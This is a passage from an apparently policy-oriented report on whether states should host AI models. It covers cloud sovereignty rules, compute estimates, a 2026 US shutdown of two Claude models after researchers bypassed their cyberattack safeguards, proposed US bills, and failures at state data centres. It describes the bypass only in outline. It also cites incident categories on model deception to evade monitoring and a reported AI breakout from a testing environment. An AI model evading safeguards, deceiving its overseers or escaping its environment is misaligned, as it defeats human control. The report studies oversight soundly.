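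The main dispute for a hosting mandate is whether the duties will reach private companies. Under the Commission's text, private operators in critical sectors such as banking and health can choose whether to assess their own cloud use, though the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that European telecoms operators welcome Parliament's draft but are uneasy about extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), does want public demand to support European providers, many of which are presumably its own members. Even if the requirements were extended, private hosts would still run the machines.

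### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea uses a security certificate to decide which cloud companies may serve its public bodies. The Cloud Security Assurance Program long required providers to keep government customers on physically separate machines, which kept the big American companies out. Since 2023 the program has had three tiers, and at the lowest a provider may separate customers by software alone. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have obtained the lowest-tier certificate. Systems and data must stay in Korea, but the provider may be foreign-owned. The rules at this tier keep data from being physically moved abroad but do little to protect it from the CLOUD Act, which applies to American companies wherever their machines are.

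Saudi Arabia has considered almost the opposite approach in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which would allow data centres on Saudi territory to operate under another country's law. The communications regulator published the draft for comment in April 2025. A foreign government could have a site for its own use, with protections like those of an embassy. Companies could also host foreign customers' data under the law of the customers' country, with Saudi courts assisting that country's courts. The draft is meant to attract investment from countries that would otherwise hesitate to keep data in the kingdom.

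The Korean rules give a lot of weight to location and little to ownership. The Saudi draft would separate location from legal control completely, so a machine in Riyadh could be subject to a court in Europe. Hosting mandates usually assume that a state controls whatever is on its territory, but a government can give up part of that control, as the Saudi draft would allow.

### What the rules leave out

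Most of these rules govern who can access a customer's data and who can interrupt the service, and they barely regulate what a model does. A SecNumCloud auditor checks the building, staff, software and contracts, so certification does not show that anyone has tested the model. A host could meet every SecNumCloud requirement described above and still serve a model that helps people write computer viruses.

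The EU criteria contain one clause specifically about AI. From level 2 upwards, AI systems operated by a foreign country or company may not learn from data generated by use of the service. Irion points out that this does not clearly cover everything customers put into the service, and does not expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on customers' data inside the EU. The clause protects data and does not address how dangerous a model is. The EU regulates model risks through the AI Act, which the Commission notes does not cover sovereignty, and a developer can comply with that Act from a data centre in Virginia.

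It's also unclear whether level 4, the strictest level, would restrict which models a host can run. It forbids foreign control over how the software develops, and EU law defines software as computer code. Model weights are numbers, so a lawyer could argue that they are not software. If that argument holds, a level 4 host could run an American or Chinese model. If weights do count as software, the rule would exclude nearly all current frontier models, including many open-weight ones whose developers decide what the next version will be.

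The enforcement powers also apply only to infringements of the sovereignty rules. National authorities could inspect a cloud company's premises, question its staff, order it to end an infringement and impose fines. A model that had begun to cause harm would not by itself infringe those rules, so officials would need another law to stop it.

The two kinds of rule conflict in one respect. Level 2 requires a host to block any remote feature in foreign software that could disrupt the service, and to have a migration plan in case a foreign state imposes restrictions. A feature that let an American developer withdraw a dangerous model from every data centre at once would closely resemble the features that hosts must block. A European law that combined sovereignty with safety would need to give somebody in Europe the power to shut a model down, and the developer would need to tell them quickly when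 something went wrong. A private host under a legal duty could hold that power as well as an official could.

### The laws nearest to a mandate

Several countries have tied AI more closely to state infrastructure than Europe has, but none seems to require private companies to run their AI services for the public on government computers.

Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, creates a national AI platform that public bodies and developers share. The state uses it to gather data and offer AI services through an operator that the government chooses. The law does not appear to stop private companies from serving their own models from their own machines, so it mainly affects hosting for the state's own projects.

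Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, applies to a much larger group because it covers companies that develop, supply or deploy AI in the country, including foreign ones. Their duties depend mainly on how risky the system is. The law also provides for national AI infrastructure, but it does not seem to require operators of ordinary private chatbots to use that infrastructure.

Russia's proposals on "trusted" models concern AI in state information systems and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure in Russian law includes many private organisations, such as banks, hospitals and energy companies, so the proposals would cover more of the private sector than the Commission's text does. They would require a bank to use an approved model, but the bank could presumably still run it in its own data centre or a private one.

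A hosting mandate would need to combine rules for the general market with state-run computing, which these countries have so far kept separate. Vietnam's law covers the general market but leaves hosting mostly private, while Kazakhstan has a state platform but apparently doesn't require the market to use it. In China, filing rules cover public chatbots, while the shared computing serves government offices.

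The Commission's proposal contains one scheme for true public hosting, the EuroCloud Federation. A public body that owns its hardware, directly or through a company it controls, could offer computing services to other public bodies and charge no more than its costs. Participation would be voluntary, and the services would not be open to the public. Still, the scheme is the closest thing to a state host in current European plans, and a group of ministries could use it to run an open-weight model together.

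### How much computing power states own

Whether a state could host its country's AI depends first on how many chips it has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. Companies owned about 40 per cent of their computing power in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the total and China 15 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the shift to company ownership is large, and it happened because companies were spending far more than any government.

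The largest private system also outperforms the largest public one. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. The strongest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had about 22 per cent of Colossus's performance. In October 2025 Amazon said that the cluster it had built for Anthropic already contained nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips, which are individually weaker than NVIDIA's best.

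The table lists some of the largest publicly owned systems, with approximate numbers of chips.

| System | Owner | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US Department of Energy | 64,000 (Intel) |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | 44,000 (AMD) |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy | 38,000 (AMD) |
| JUPITER, Germany | European and German public bodies | 24,000 (NVIDIA) |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss public university sector | 11,000 (NVIDIA) |
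| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | British public funders | 5,400 (NVIDIA) |

Together these six have about 186,000 chips, fewer than Colossus alone, and some are several years old. They are also used for other work. El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, and the European machines mostly run scientific projects for which researchers apply months in advance.

Bigger public projects are under way, but companies have a large part in them. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, which it planned to build with NVIDIA and Oracle. The EU plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects private investors to pay much of the cost. Ownership is also hard to classify in countries such as China, where state-owned telecoms companies run large data centres but operate commercially.

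### How many chips a national service would need

The number of chips follows from a simple formula:

chips needed = tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × utilisation)

The tokens include those a model reads as well as those it writes. Utilisation is the average share of installed capacity in use. It is always below 1 because a service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some of them are idle at night.

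The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for one day in February 2025. Its service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of about 227 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight NVIDIA H800 chips. That is about 4,950 tokens per second per chip, counting tokens both read and written, and a utilisation of 227 ÷ 278, or 0.82. The throughput overstates how much work the chips did, because more than half of the tokens read were repeats that the system had already processed and stored.

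For a low case, take a service that handles two trillion tokens a day, the volume in Cankaya's estimate of the cost of checking answers. Two trillion tokens a day is about 23.1 million a second. With DeepSeek's efficiency, the service would need

23.1 million ÷ (4,950 × 0.82) ≈ 5,700 chips

JUPITER has four times as many. Several European governments could therefore run a service of this size on machines they already own, if they were willing to take them away from scientists.

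For a high case, take Google's statement in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 500 million a second. Suppose too that the model is larger than DeepSeek's and that users write fewer repetitive requests, so that each chip manages 1,000 tokens a second. This is close to DeepSeek's rate if one counts only the tokens it wrote. With a utilisation of 0.5, the service would need

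500 million ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) = 1 million chips

That is about seven times as many as Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier have together. Google's figure covers the whole world and includes the automatic summaries in its search engine, so it's much too high for most countries. But it covers only one company and is more than a year old. For the United States, where people and companies use several large AI services heavily, a need for hundreds of thousands of chips seems plausible.

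The number of chips needed depends heavily on assumptions about efficiency. With DeepSeek's figures, Google's traffic would need only about 124,000 chips, an eighth of the high case. A state that hired good engineers and served smaller models might therefore need far fewer chips. But it would probably be unwise to plan on DeepSeek's efficiency, because the state would be serving many developers' models at once, and each unpopular model would still need its own chips.

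Neither case includes the spare machines a state would want at a second site in case of fire, or the extra chips that sealed machines require.

### Does the shortage explain why states certify private hosts?

A government that ordered every public AI service onto state machines next year would have too little computing power, so it would have to close most services, ration their use or take over private data centres. Taking over data centres would end the shortage immediately, but it would be nationalisation, with the same buildings and probably the same staff. Building new capacity is slow. The European Commission hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and it has proposed a 12-month limit on permitting in special zones because delays are a serious obstacle. Connect Europe fears that a few large projects could crowd out smaller ones in those zones. A state building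 its own data centres would compete for the same land and electricity.

The shortage explains much less about the government's own use. Suppose a country has a million officials who each use 100,000 tokens a day, enough for a lot of drafting and summarising. At DeepSeek's efficiency, this would take fewer than 300 chips if the work were spread evenly over the day, or about 900 if it all fell within eight hours. If each official ran AI agents that used five million tokens a day, evenly spread work would take about 14,000 chips. That is still well below the number in Germany's JUPITER, yet France and the Commission rely mainly on certified private hosts for their public bodies.

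States must therefore have other reasons for using private clouds instead of hosting AI models themselves. The Commission openly wants public purchasing to help European cloud companies grow, and a state host would take those customers away. A ministry also needs more than chips. Its documents, databases and email are already in a provider's cloud, and an AI assistant is most useful next to them. States also have trouble hiring the engineers they would need. And if the aim is to keep foreign governments out, a French company with French shareholders does this about as well as a French ministry would.

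That last reason would not satisfy someone who wants a mandate for safety. Certification works for sovereignty because an auditor can check the owner, the address and the staff list, which rarely change. A safety certificate would need to cover which weights are running and what tests they passed, and because a model can change in an afternoon, inspectors would have to check far more often than once a year. Re-running sampled answers, as described earlier, would be a good way to do this. The certificate would still be cheaper than a million chips, and governments could add it to their existing schemes.

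## The June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models

A certificate determines who may host a model, but no government has yet used one to stop a model in an emergency. In June 2026 the US government stopped two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by applying export-control law to Anthropic. The models ran on machines operated by private companies.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend their systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. The US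 government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested those safeguards before the release.

Amazon hosts Claude models in its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. That week its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

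By Anthropic's account, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 pm on Friday 12 June. It did not. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and the public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Older Claude models stayed available.

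LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Amazon, which had raised the alarm, therefore also carried out part of the shutdown, at Anthropic's request and apparently without receiving a government order itself.

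On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, more than 18 days after switching it off.

### What officials and the company each say happened

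Officials said Amazon had found a real flaw in the safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. They checked the findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had proof. They then spent hours urging Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Lutnick's letter cited a broader fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

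Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Politico that officials had never asked for cooperation and had simply set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

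Anthropic has since published more technical evidence than the officials have. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any ordinary defender would ask. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

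Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, and Amazon's researchers did get past a safeguard. But officials have offered the public little support for the order beyond their own confidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he considered unnecessary for this kind of letter. Since the Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, published evidence would have helped show that the order was about safety.

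### Would a state host have done better?

Stopping a model in an emergency involves six steps. Somebody has to detect the problem, decide how serious it is, order a response, carry it out, confirm that it worked and later restore the service.

Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, which they could have done wherever it was hosted. Government testers had seen Fable 5 before release and, according to people close to Anthropic, raised no objection. State hosting would have had one advantage, because the government could have searched the logs for other people using the bypass. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes an unconfirmed report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using it. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. But Anthropic already kept Fable 5 conversations to investigate bypasses,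 so a law could have required it to run the search and let an inspector watch.

Government ownership of the data centre would not have settled the dispute, because both sides knew about Amazon's findings and disagreed about how dangerous they were. It was also unclear whose decision it was. Bessent was Amazon's point of contact although he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Kessler said that assessment belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

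Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria, and is drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

- How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- How many different kinds of attack it works for
- How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- How easily other people could learn it

Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the third, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but each side would have had to say which criterion it was worried about. A state host would need such a scale just as much. If the same officials ran the machines and judged the danger, fewer people would be able to challenge the score.

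State hosting would have helped most with the order itself. Lutnick issued it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters are not new, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and one concerning the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

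Both grounds depend on treating remote use of a model as an export. But the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's server was not an export unless the technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

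If the government had owned the machines, it could have turned the models off as their operator, without having to treat a chatbot conversation as an export. It would still have needed rules on when it could cut off a developer and its customers. A statute allowing officials to suspend models on private machines would solve the same legal problem without government ownership.

The company carried out the order about four hours and forty minutes after the letter arrived, or nine hours after the 1 pm call. Officials spent much of that time trying to persuade the company. A state host could probably have shut the models down in minutes, so state hosting would have saved at most nine hours, for a model that had already been public for three days. The delay probably mattered little in this case because the bypass exposed known flaws, but nine hours would matter a great deal during an attack on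 a power grid.

The shutdown was also imprecise. Officials wanted to keep foreign nationals out, but hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5. Defenders lost Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws before attackers did. British MP Al Carns said hospitals in his country had been piloting the model. To cut off only foreigners, a state host would have had to make every user log in with official identity papers. Even then, business accounts would have been a problem, as in the insurance example.

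Officials seem to have relied on Anthropic to confirm the shutdown, and on the fact that customers could no longer reach the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether their software vendors could keep routing requests to a suspended model, and to record when access ended. Such requests fail if every host has switched the model off, which for Fable 5 meant Anthropic's own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Confirming a shutdown at one state host would be simpler than at four private ones, though an inspector could still visit all four. Neither arrangement would reveal whether the developer's staff were using the model internally.

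Restoring the service took by far the longest, and a state host could have done little to speed it up. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers would still have had to do this work under a mandate, and it would have been harder if the law had denied them access to the logs.

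The conditions for the models' return went well beyond fixing the fault. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists commitments to look for security risks and fix them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing capacity. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had led officials to lift the restrictions. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the list of approved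 organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Stolen weights and models outside control

The bypass was a mild emergency, since the developer cooperated and nobody had taken the model away. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers worse ones. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

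- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises the catastrophic risk

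Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling such incidents and pay an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. The June bypass would probably not count as any of the four kinds of incident, because nobody touched the weights and nobody has shown that it caused harm.

Stolen weights would pose the opposite problem to the one in June. Deciding to act would be easy, since hardly anyone would dispute that the theft of a frontier model is serious, but a shutdown order would achieve almost nothing. The thieves would run their copy elsewhere while hospitals and software companies lost access to the model. The useful responses are tracing the thieves, warning likely victims and repairing software flaws before anyone exploits them. An intelligence agency can do the first two without owning a data centre. For the third, the June executive order on AI security calls for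 a vulnerability clearinghouse, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

A mandate might do more to prevent theft. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's platform and three commercial clouds, and a mandate could leave only Anthropic's copy and the state's. Thieves would have fewer targets, but a break-in at the state's site would expose more models.

Speed matters much more when a model acts outside its developer's control. Companies increasingly let agents work for hours with access to other computers. Switching the model off stops an agent from acting further, but it doesn't stop programs the agent has already started on a customer's machine, so customers would also need a warning and instructions. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be far too long. Officials took about a day in June to go from Amazon's warning to a complete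 shutdown, and even that could be too long.

A state or private host could act in minutes if someone on duty had the authority. Anthropic says it is creating a team to watch for reports of bypasses around the clock, and that it will start countermeasures immediately if it confirms one of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. That plan depends on the company's own judgement of severity, which officials distrusted in June. A law could instead let an official order a short pause on thin evidence. The pause would lapse unless the government justified it to a court within a few days. Under such a rule, the June shutdown could have happened just as fast, but officials would have had to show their evidence long before the 18 days were up.

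A hosting mandate is least likely to catch incidents inside the developer's own laboratory. In a July press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Congresswoman Houchin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. A rule about where the public's models run would not have covered that system while it was in testing, but inspectors at the company might have seen the breakout.

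### American proposals that stop short of state hosting

Fable 5 appeared one week after Executive Order 14409 invited companies to submit models for testing before release. Several people told reporters that officials regarded the model as the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Participation is formally voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

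Early access is a limited safeguard. Officials had tested Fable 5, yet Amazon found a bypass within two days of its release. Testing also takes staff, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

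Under Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, developers would have to give the NSA at least 21 days with a model before release, along with the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it. King & Spalding point out that the agency could then only offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, after a seven-day warning. The bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days, or who settles disagreements over the results. It would therefore have left the government in much the same position as on 12 June, knowing more about the model but with no clearer right to stop it. It would also give the state a working copy of every covered model's weights, which is a large part of what a hosting mandate would do, and the NSA would have to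 protect those copies from theft.

Three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would regulate releases most strictly, requiring approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would install resident inspectors and make developers liable for harm that a model's unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

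| Measure | What officials would receive | Could they block a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Access up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Not under the order itself | In effect since 2 June |
| Secure AI Act | Weights and software for the NSA, at least 21 days before release | No | Introduced in July, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans and outside audits | Yes | Revised since July, not law |
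| MONITOR Act | An application for each advanced model | Yes, by refusing approval | Introduced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Daily access through evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

A power to block would have resolved the doubts about Lutnick's authority but not the dispute over evidence, which the wording of a law could decide. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes publicly available information from catastrophic risk, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, that exclusion would not have helped Anthropic. Without such wording, each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors' models. But a regulator applying it strictly could withdraw a new model for something that older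 models already do.

None of the bills would move models onto government computers or override stronger state laws. As an alternative, leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding cite reports that Bessent has discussed the proposal with the companies.

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If another developer refuses to withdraw a model before then, the administration will probably have to rely on the same export law it used in June.

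## Failures of state-run data centres

Officials deliberately stopped Fable 5 in June 2026. Attacks or accidents can also shut down data centres, which is why critics call a state host a single point of failure. Hackers shut down a state data centre in Indonesia in 2024, and a fire shut down one in South Korea in 2025, though neither is known to have served a frontier model to the public.

### The fire in Daejeon

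The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers for much of South Korea's government. On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at its Daejeon headquarters when a fire broke out. It burned for nearly 22 hours, destroyed 96 systems in one computer room and stopped hundreds more. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* lists some of the services people lost just before the Chuseok holiday, including mobile identity cards, the Government24 portal, some postal services and the website for reserving crematoriums.

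Officials first counted 647 systems halted by the NIRS fire. Two weeks later they corrected the number to 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The full list was in the centre's own management system, which had also gone down, so officials could not see it until that system was restored.

The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that it held 858 terabytes and had 125,000 users. NIRS had not backed it up because it ran on slow, very high-capacity storage. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work there. Officials believed that final reports had survived, since staff also filed those in a separate document system, Onnara.

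Few systems could switch to another server. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) cites figures from a member of parliament's office showing that 28 of the 647 systems had server-level disaster recovery, meaning a second server that takes over when the main one fails. Nineteen had storage-level recovery, which copies the data but leaves engineers to rebuild the service. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a second server.

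| Date | Days after the fire | Systems restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | 6 | 110 of 647 (17%) |
| 9 October 2025 | 13 | 193 of 709 (27%) |
| 30 December 2025 | 95 | 709 of 709 |

Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 destroyed systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). Work started slowly, partly because cleaners had to take equipment apart to remove dust before anyone could test it. Engineers did not always restore the important systems first. If they had, the table would exaggerate the harm, because it counts every system equally. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* (2026) explains that delays to some important systems led the government to re-grade all 15,033 public systems by their effect on daily life instead of their number of users.

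The disease control agency coped better than most. Its reporting system stayed down until 28 October, but within a day staff had a telephone line for the most dangerous infections and online forms for the others. The forms ran on the commercial services Naver and Google. For the diseases the agency later compared, the forms recorded 3,913 cases, and the official system recorded 4,098 once it had caught up.

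### What the auditors found

South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published its findings on the 2025 data centre fire in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the main contractor for the battery work had hired another company, which passed the job to two unlicensed firms. NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their licences. Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026) adds that the workers switched off only one of eight battery racks and did not insulate the cables properly.

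During the fire, NIRS staff skipped the steps in their manual for cutting power to the server rooms and covering the machines with waterproof sheets. They also asked firefighters not to spray water, in case it damaged the network. The firefighters began using water about three hours after the fire started.

The auditors also found that an official had refused to let the National Fire Agency inspect the centre before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone. This failure is more typical of a state site than hiring a bad contractor, which any host can do. Herald Business dates the refusal to May 2024, while The Korea Times puts it five months before the fire. Either way, the inspectors never saw the room that burned, although they worked for the same government. A site that held frontier models would have much better grounds for secrecy than an ordinary server room, and its managers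 could cite those grounds to turn away safety inspectors, log auditors or foreign officials verifying a treaty.

The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), while NIRS had estimated 59.7 billion. Most of the auditors' figure is indirect damage, covering lost files, officials' wasted time and the cost to citizens, and it depends on how they valued people's time. But direct damage alone came to 101.7 billion won, more than NIRS had estimated.

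They also found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and their backup in the same computer room. Only 54 systems had any disaster recovery, and engineers used it for seven of them. The criminal case was still open more than a year after the fire. Financial News' *공소청 '국가 전산망 마비' 국정자원 화재 사건 보완수사 요구* (2026) reports that prosecutors sent it back to the police in October 2026 for further investigation.

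NIRS had known for years that it needed a backup site. The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* dates the plan for a centre in Gongju to 2008, with completion due in 2012. Construction began in 2019, after two feasibility reviews and seven failed attempts to choose a contractor, and the building was ready in May 2023. That November the government's administrative network failed, and officials redesigned the centre to run live alongside the main one. This delayed it again, and it had still not opened when the Daejeon centre burned.

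During those years the government was stricter with companies than with itself. In October 2022 a battery fire at a private data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, took down KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use. The government then required some companies to keep duplicate systems. Under a hosting mandate, one part of the state would write such rules and another would have to pay to comply with them.

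### The attack on Indonesia's data centre

On 20 June 2024, attackers encrypted the data in Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya and demanded $8 million for the key. The government refused to pay. A subsidiary of the state-owned telecoms company Telkom ran the centre, according to The Jakarta Post's *govt refuses to pay 8 million after ransomware attack on national* (2024). The service was state-owned and contractor-run.

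Officials first said the cyberattack on Indonesia's data centre had affected more than 200 agencies (ABC News, *Indonesia says a cyberattack has compromised its data center*). *Public urge immediate data collection after ransomware attack* (Tanamal and Sekar, 2024) puts the number of affected databases at 282 or more. Automatic immigration gates failed and travellers queued at airports. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98 per cent of the data in one of the two compromised centres had no backup, which the chair of the parliamentary commission called "stupidity" (Free Malaysia Today, *Bulk of Indonesian data hit by cyber attack not backed up*, 2024). The communications ministry had offered optional backup capacity, and its minister said agencies had gone without backups because of their budgets.

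The ministry had restored only five of the 282 databases by 1 July, according to The Jakarta Post's *minister apologizes for ransomware attack on national data center* (2024). Two days later the attackers released the decryption key for free and apologised, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Indonesia’s Biggest Cyber-Attack Prompts Data Center Audit*, and the ministry confirmed that the key worked. About 90 per cent of services were back by 9 August, according to Shafira's *Temporary National Data Center recovers 90 pct of services after June cyberattack* (2024). It is not known how long recovery would have taken without the key. Shafira also mentions a leaked document that gave the administrator's password as "Admin#1234".

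Immigration was one of the first services to return, after officials moved its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Security Management's *Indonesia Refuses to Pay $8M Ransom in Data Center Cyberattack*.

The ministry, the cyber agency and Telkom blamed each other for the failure, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* (2024). This was partly a result of state hosting, since an Indonesian agency could hardly sue its own government or move to another host, as a business usually can when a private host loses its data. The rule on backups changed within two weeks of the attack, and a senior minister said they were "now mandatory, not optional", according to the Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Ensures Normal Operations at Temporary National Data Center* (2024).

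### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

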